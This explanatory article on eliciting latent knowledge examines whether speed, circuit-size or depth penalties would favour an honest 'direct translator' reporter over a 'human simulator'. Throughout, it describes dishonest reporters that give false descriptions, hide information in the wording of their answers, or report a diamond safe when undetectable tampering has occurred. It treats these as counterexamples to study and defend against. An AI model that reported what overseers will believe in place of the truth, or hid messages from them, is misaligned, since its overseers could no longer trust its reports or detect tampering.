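Another strategy from the contest would let the predictor use its own reporter to save computation. Partway through a forecast, the reporter describes the situation in human terms to a second AI, which is very good at inference in the human Bayes net. The predictor then uses the second AI's conclusions to finish the forecast. A direct translator could save the predictor computation this way, but a human simulator would be useless because it has to do the human inference itself before it can describe the situation.

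ARC's counterexample is a reporter that gives the second AI the same help with a false description. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation. The reporter could describe a room with a computer in the corner running that calculation, and make everything else in the room depend on the output. The second AI would then do the calculation to infer what happens next. This could save more time than an honest description, even though the room doesn't exist.

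Other entries rewarded the reporter for answers that helped a second AI with limited computing power do a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The simplest way for the reporter to cheat is to hide information in the wording of its answers. Several entries guarded against this by allowing only a few possible answers and checking their consistency, which could make hidden messages much harder to compute. The reporter could still hide information in its answers about details the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Trainers can avoid irrelevant questions, but where tampering is plausible, the footage doesn't settle many relevant facts either, including whether any tampering occurred.

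### Translation as an ingredient

Christiano and colleagues doubt that complete honesty will be exactly the best policy under a speed penalty. They would be satisfied if the reporter with the lowest loss used direct translation as part of its strategy, even if it sometimes did something else. They think the hardest part of the problem is finding any training task for which direct translation is a useful part of the solution.

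Suppose direct translation takes 10^9 steps and human simulation takes 10^12. A quick check of the footage takes 10^6 steps and settles 90% of the training questions, perhaps by answering that the diamond is safe if nobody has entered the room. A reporter that runs this check first and translates only when necessary takes about 10^8 steps on average, so a time penalty favors it over a reporter that always translates. But it gives the wrong answer about any thief who stays off camera. If the reporter used simulation instead of translation after the check, it would take about 10^11 steps on average, so translation is the faster fallback by a factor of a thousand.

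If the trainers knew about the quick check, they could hold it fixed and search for the component that works best with it. The speed penalty would lead them to the direct translator, which they could then use without the check, at 10^9 steps per question. In practice they won't know which shortcuts a reporter would learn, because the shortcuts depend on the predictor, the human model and the training data.

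Christiano and his coauthors hope to find the shortcuts and the translator together through imitative generalization, a proposed training method. It searches for the change to the human picture of the world that would let people, with help from AI assistants, predict the data best, and it penalizes changes that people consider improbable. A trained model estimates what people would predict after each change, so the search doesn't have to consult them every time. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains that the aim is to give overseers the knowledge that a powerful model has. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces the idea to an earlier proposal by Christiano and notes that its details still needed work.

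For ELK, the people would have the same task as the reporter, which is to answer the training questions correctly while keeping the speed penalty low. The search would look for information that helps them do this, which might include both the quick check and the direct translator. Afterward, the trainers would give them the same information and ask for the most accurate answers instead. Unlike a trained reporter, the people could recognize that the quick check only saved time and leave it out.

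This approach depends first on a speed penalty that makes translation useful to a dishonest reporter. Christiano and his coauthors consider it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better regularizers would make the typical bad reporter use translation, and they are most hopeful about combining computation penalties with consistency checks. The search must also find the translator in a form that people can use. That could take more computation than training a network that mixes the translator with the shortcuts, in which case the method would need too much computation to compete with ordinary training.

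## Choosing which computation to penalize and how heavily

The penalty described so far counts only the reporter's own computation time. It leaves out everything the predictor computes, including the finished video that the human simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues also consider a broader penalty that counts the reporter's computation plus whatever computation the predictor needed to produce the values the reporter reads.

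### Charging for part of the predictor's work

The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes. If the predictor works forward through time, it will determine that a thief took the diamond at minute 5 long before it reaches the final frame. The direct translator can stop there and answer that the diamond is gone. The human simulator needs the whole video, because a person might notice something later. The thief might have put a fake screen in front of the camera that rips at minute 50.

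Suppose the video lasts an hour and the predictor takes 10^12 steps per minute of video. As in the earlier example with 10^13 nodes, translation takes 10^11 steps and human inference takes 10^9. If only the reporter's time counts, the translator is a hundred times slower. If the predictor's share counts too, the translator takes 5.1 × 10^12 steps in total and the simulator takes about 6 × 10^13, roughly twelve times as many. A larger predictor increases both totals, so the translator doesn't automatically lose its advantage as AI systems grow.

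The penalty must still count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and rederive everything else without being penalized. In the pseudocode, the reporter gets only the inputs and the random numbers from which the predictor builds its scenario, and the penalty covers all the time it uses. The reporter must then recompute any fact it needs, and later facts take longer because they depend on earlier ones.

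In the counterexample, running the predictor now takes up most of the computation. A reporter can avoid much of it by looking for an argument that the answer is already settled, perhaps with a faster and less accurate simulation. An honest reporter would stop when it found an argument that the diamond will be in the room, whereas a dishonest one could stop when it found an argument that *either* the diamond will be in the room *or* a person will believe that it is.

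Suppose a robber tampers with the camera at minute 2, so skillfully that nobody will ever find a clue, and will take the diamond at minute 20 only if nobody can detect the theft. At minute 2, what people will believe is already settled, but whether the theft will happen is not. The dishonest reporter answers that the diamond is safe without predicting the next 18 minutes. Training could teach it this shortcut if the shortcut ever saved time on a training question, such as one where a camera froze on a picture of the diamond and the diamond stayed in place.

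This reporter translates whenever an argument about the diamond itself comes first, so Christiano and his coauthors see it as an example of the mixed strategy from which imitative generalization might extract a translator.

### Steps, gates and depth

A speed prior is any preference for models that need less computation, usually combined with a preference for short descriptions. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) distinguishes several kinds. Some are based on the number of steps a program takes, either on average or in the worst case. Others are based on the model's size or depth as a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates without loops. Circuit size is the total number of gates and measures total work, while circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output and measures how long the work takes if as much of it as possible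 happens in parallel.

Whether the penalty applies to average or maximum time affects which shortcuts a reporter learns. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), which extends speed penalties to models that behave well only during training, favors the average, because a penalty on the maximum leaves spare time on every easier question. But penalizing the average encourages a reporter to take shortcuts. The quick check of the footage described earlier cuts the average from 10^9 steps to about 10^8. It raises the maximum slightly, to 10^9 + 10^6, because the reporter still has to translate when the check is inconclusive. A penalty on the maximum would therefore discourage the check, but it would let the reporter simulate a person, without added penalty, on any question where that took less than 10^9 steps.

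Several network designs could let trainers penalize the computation a network actually uses. With early exiting, trainers attach an output to each hidden layer and penalize answers that come from later layers. With pondering, the network feeds its output back in as a scratchpad, and trainers penalize the number of passes. Pondering is coarser because each extra pass runs the whole network again.

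### Balancing bits against steps

Running time alone cannot define a prior over programs. Infinitely many programs finish within a hundred steps, so equally fast programs can't all get the same positive probability. Penalizing length as well solves this, but someone must then decide how heavily to penalize each step relative to each bit of program length.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that penalizing time fails when the penalty is very strong or very weak. A strong enough penalty selects a lookup table that memorizes the training answers. With a weak penalty, selection depends mostly on description complexity, and the direct translator may need a much longer description than the human simulator, so the human simulator could be selected instead.

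Take the score bits + *w* × steps, where *w* is the price of a step and the lowest score wins. The numbers are again invented:

- The human simulator has 10^5 bits and takes 10^9 steps.
- The direct translator has 2 × 10^5 bits and takes 10^6 steps.
- The table has 10^7 bits and takes 20 steps. It could hold about a million answers at ten bits each, since 20 yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out one entry in a million.

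| *w* | Human simulator | Direct translator | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 2.0 × 10^5 | 1.0 × 10^7 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.0 × 10^7 |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^8 | 1.0 × 10^7 |

The translator beats the simulator once *w* exceeds about 10^-4, where the steps it saves outweigh its extra 10^5 bits, and it beats the table as long as *w* stays below about 9.8. A trainer who aimed for about 0.03, the middle of this range on a log scale, could miss by a factor of a hundred in either direction and still get the translator.

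Now suppose the predictor is so alien that translation needs 2 × 10^7 bits. The table is then both shorter and faster than the translator, so it beats the translator at every *w*, though the simulator still beats the table when *w* is below about 0.01. More training questions would help by making the table longer. With ten million answers, the table would need 10^8 bits, and the translator would win again for *w* between about 0.02 and 80. But the breaker can always describe a predictor that needs an even longer translator.

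Trainers could look for the right penalty weight by starting with a high one and lowering it until the reporter also does well on questions held out of training. The table would fail this test because it has no entries for new questions. In the original example, training would switch from the table to the translator just below a weight of 9.8, and the trainers could stop there. If translation took 2 × 10^7 bits, training would switch from the table to the simulator instead. The simulator would do just as well on the held-out questions, because people can only check answers in cases where the simulator is right. Even the table may be harder to exclude than it seems. One reader of *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* objected that most models passing such a test would still be memorizers, with the smallest patch needed to pass.

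The older literature charges for time much more lightly. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) gives the formula for Levin complexity, which is the smallest value of

program length + log(running time)

among the programs that produce a given output. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the running time costs one bit. The simulator in the example takes a thousand times as long as the translator, which would cost it only about ten bits, while the translator's description is 100,000 bits longer. Schmidhuber's original speed prior, from 2002, also only halves a program's weight when its running time doubles. Neither would rescue the translator here, so a speed penalty for ELK has to charge for steps much more directly.

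Penalizing circuit size avoids the need to choose *w*, because the number of gates already serves as a kind of description length. If each step takes roughly one gate, the simulator needs about 10^9 gates, the table 10^7 and the translator 10^6, so the penalty favors the translator. This is close to setting *w* to 1, and it favors the translator only because 1 happens to lie in the right range. If the translator took 10^8 steps, the penalty would favor the table instead. Hubinger considers circuit size the best way to avoid the tuning problem but gives no reason why its particular balance should suit ELK.

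Penalizing depth favors memorization more, since a table with *n* entries needs a depth of only about log *n*. A commenter pointed out that some circuits are still shallower than a table. For example, a circuit that reports whether a number is odd only has to read one digit, so its depth is constant. Hubinger replied that realistic tasks need more depth than a table does. The commenter also proposed counting the time signals take to travel along wires. In three dimensions, reaching any of *n* entries takes time proportional to the cube root of *n*, or the square root if heat limits how densely gates can be packed. For a million entries, that is 100 or 1,000 steps instead of 20, ignoring constants, which would still be far fewer than the translator's 10^6.

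### Whether fast models generalize

A speed penalty could also select a reporter that translates badly. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of a model that learns to predict perfect spheres bouncing in a box. During training, most spheres collide only with their neighbors. The simplest rule checks every pair for collisions, but a faster one checks only nearby pairs, which works until the spheres mix. With 1,000 spheres, the simplest rule checks 499,500 pairs, while the faster rule checks 5,000 if each sphere has ten neighbors.

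A reporter could save time in the same way. If no thief in the training data left a glass replica, the fastest translator might recognize a diamond by its outline without checking what it is made of. It would then report that a replica was a diamond, even though it read the predictor's knowledge honestly.

The reply is that more varied training data would include some mixing, and that a prior based on circuit size would at least handle collisions at new positions within a region. The comparison with an ideal preference for simplicity is also unfair, because nobody can practically implement one. For ELK, varied data helps only with variations that people can label, such as glass replicas, and not with tampering they don't understand.

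Another objection comes from double descent. As networks grow, their error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where they can just fit all their training data, then falls again. If size is a proxy for computation time, the fastest model that fits the training data is the one at this peak, so it generalizes poorly.

However, size is a doubtful stand-in for speed. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of multiplications, but the layers still run in the same number of sequential stages. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected that double descent experiments vary the width, so the networks they compare have approximately the same speed. Hubinger replied that networks with a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform about equally well, so a penalty on depth need not hurt performance. This answers the objection only for penalties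 on depth, not for penalties on total computation.

A network's size can also overstate the computation its function requires. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that in wide feedforward networks, a disproportionate share of parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A large network may therefore generalize well by learning a function that a small one could have computed. The proof concerns networks found by random search, and it is less clear which functions practical training methods favor.

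According to *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), some problems need more sequential steps as they get larger, and solving them at a fixed depth can require exponentially more width. If translation is such a problem, a heavy penalty on depth could make an honest reporter too large to build.

The choice of penalty might also matter less than it appears to. A reporter may run its own search for an algorithm to answer with, and the fastest search tends to find algorithms that are easy to find, which are usually simple. A speed penalty on the reporter could then become a preference for simplicity in the algorithm it finds, which may favor the human simulator. Hubinger replies that simplicity priors have the same weakness, since the simplest search procedure need not look for the simplest algorithm either.

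### Rewarding dependence on the predictor

Another way to favor the direct translator, suggested by Christiano and colleagues, is to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator works only with a predictor that represents the world in a particular way, while a human simulator works with almost any predictor that supplies a video. Their counterexample is a human simulator that memorizes what its predictor looks like and answers nonsensically when paired with any other. Memorizing the predictor is easy if it has a short description.

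A later proposal from 2022, the circuit distillation prior, repairs this idea using circuit size. Let c(·) be the number of gates. A reporter's score is approximately

c(reporter) + c(predictor) − c(smallest substitute)

where the smallest substitute is the smallest predictor that would still let this reporter answer the training questions correctly. The last two terms together measure how much of the real predictor remains to be specified once the reporter is known.

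The translator looks for answers in the form in which the real predictor stores them, so its smallest substitute is the predictor itself, and the last two terms cancel. The simulator in this version takes its model of people from the predictor and uses nothing else, so its smallest substitute is just the human part. Without the extra terms, the translator wins only if

c(translator) < c(simulator)

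With them, it wins if

c(translator) < c(simulator) + c(non-human part of the predictor)

Suppose the predictor has 10^9 gates, of which 10^8 model people, and the simulator has 5 × 10^8. A translator with 1.2 × 10^9 gates would lose if only size counted, but it wins under the new score because the simulator's total rises to 1.4 × 10^9. A translator with 3 × 10^9 gates still loses, so the proposal eases the requirement without removing it. The proposal fails whenever translation needs many more gates than the predictor has, and the breaker would choose such a case.

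Memorizing the predictor no longer helps the simulator. Each gate it checks adds one gate to both the reporter and the smallest substitute, so the two changes cancel and the checking machinery is a net loss. Another test might confirm the predictor's identity with far fewer gates. The translator's extra allowance would then shrink from the size of the non-human part to the size of the test. The proposal gives reasons to think such a test is unlikely to exist but doesn't rule it out.

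The new score also penalizes memorized answers more heavily, because a table uses nothing from the predictor and its score includes all of the predictor's computation. This may not be enough, since a table with 10^7 gates in the example would score 1.01 × 10^9, which is still better than the translator's 1.2 × 10^9. The proposal also doesn't specify how to calculate the extra terms during training.

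### Evidence from trained networks

No published experiment appears to have tested a speed penalty on ELK reporters. In related experiments, networks have learned under such penalties, and the choice of penalty affected how the networks worked.

*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte, 2026) trained more than a thousand image classifiers with separate penalties on width, depth and the number of recurrent steps. Wide, shallow networks could match the accuracy of narrow, deep ones. Networks that could vary their running time by image were more accurate than fixed-time networks with the same average running time. They also ran longer on partly hidden objects, although the training images contained none. A speed penalty on a reporter requires this kind of control over running time.

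The networks with the heaviest depth penalties relied on features spread across the image, while less constrained ones relied on specific parts, such as a dog's face. Penalizing width had a similar effect, and at equal accuracy depth made only a small difference. This is weak evidence that a penalty can change how a network reaches its answers, and the experiment did not involve anything like the choice between translation and simulation.

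Speed can also be a good sign of accuracy. In *Speed is Confidence*, Dillon (2026) ran groups of small recursive networks on hard Sudoku puzzles and accepted the answer of whichever network stopped first. This gave 97% accuracy, against 91% for averaging the networks' probabilities, and took a tenth as many reasoning steps. But training can detect any wrong Sudoku answer, whereas the two reporters agree on everything that training can check, so the result doesn't indicate which reporter would stop first.

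There is some evidence that translation takes little computation in current models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work from 2022 that found, without using any labels, directions in a language model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. Reading one such direction takes a single multiplication per activation, far less computation than simulating a person's reasoning. The hard cases for ELK are those where the predictor has no such direction for the fact being asked about.

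### Training many reporters

Since nobody knows the right penalty, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice. These would include the penalty on the predictor's computation and a range of tradeoffs between speed and complexity. They would also vary the architectures, the training methods and the people who label the data. Some training inputs would be as hard as possible for a dishonest reporter, but easy for anyone who knew what had really happened. The owner would reject a plan if *any* reporter reported tampering.

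The reasoning is that a reporter that does well in training and fails later is probably doing something like human simulation, so it reports that all is well whenever things look fine. If only one reporter detects tampering that a person would have missed, its report therefore deserves more trust than the majority's. This fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or disagreeing with the others.

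In the example with bits and steps, suppose the trainers try ten values of *w*, from 10^-6 to 1,000 in multiples of ten. Training produces the simulator at the three lowest values, the translator at the next four and the table at the three highest. The tables might raise false alarms, since their answers to new questions are arbitrary, but held-out questions would identify them. All four translators would report the theft, and one would have been enough to reveal it. If translation needs 2 × 10^7 bits, none of the ten is a translator, and trying other values of *w* wouldn't produce one.
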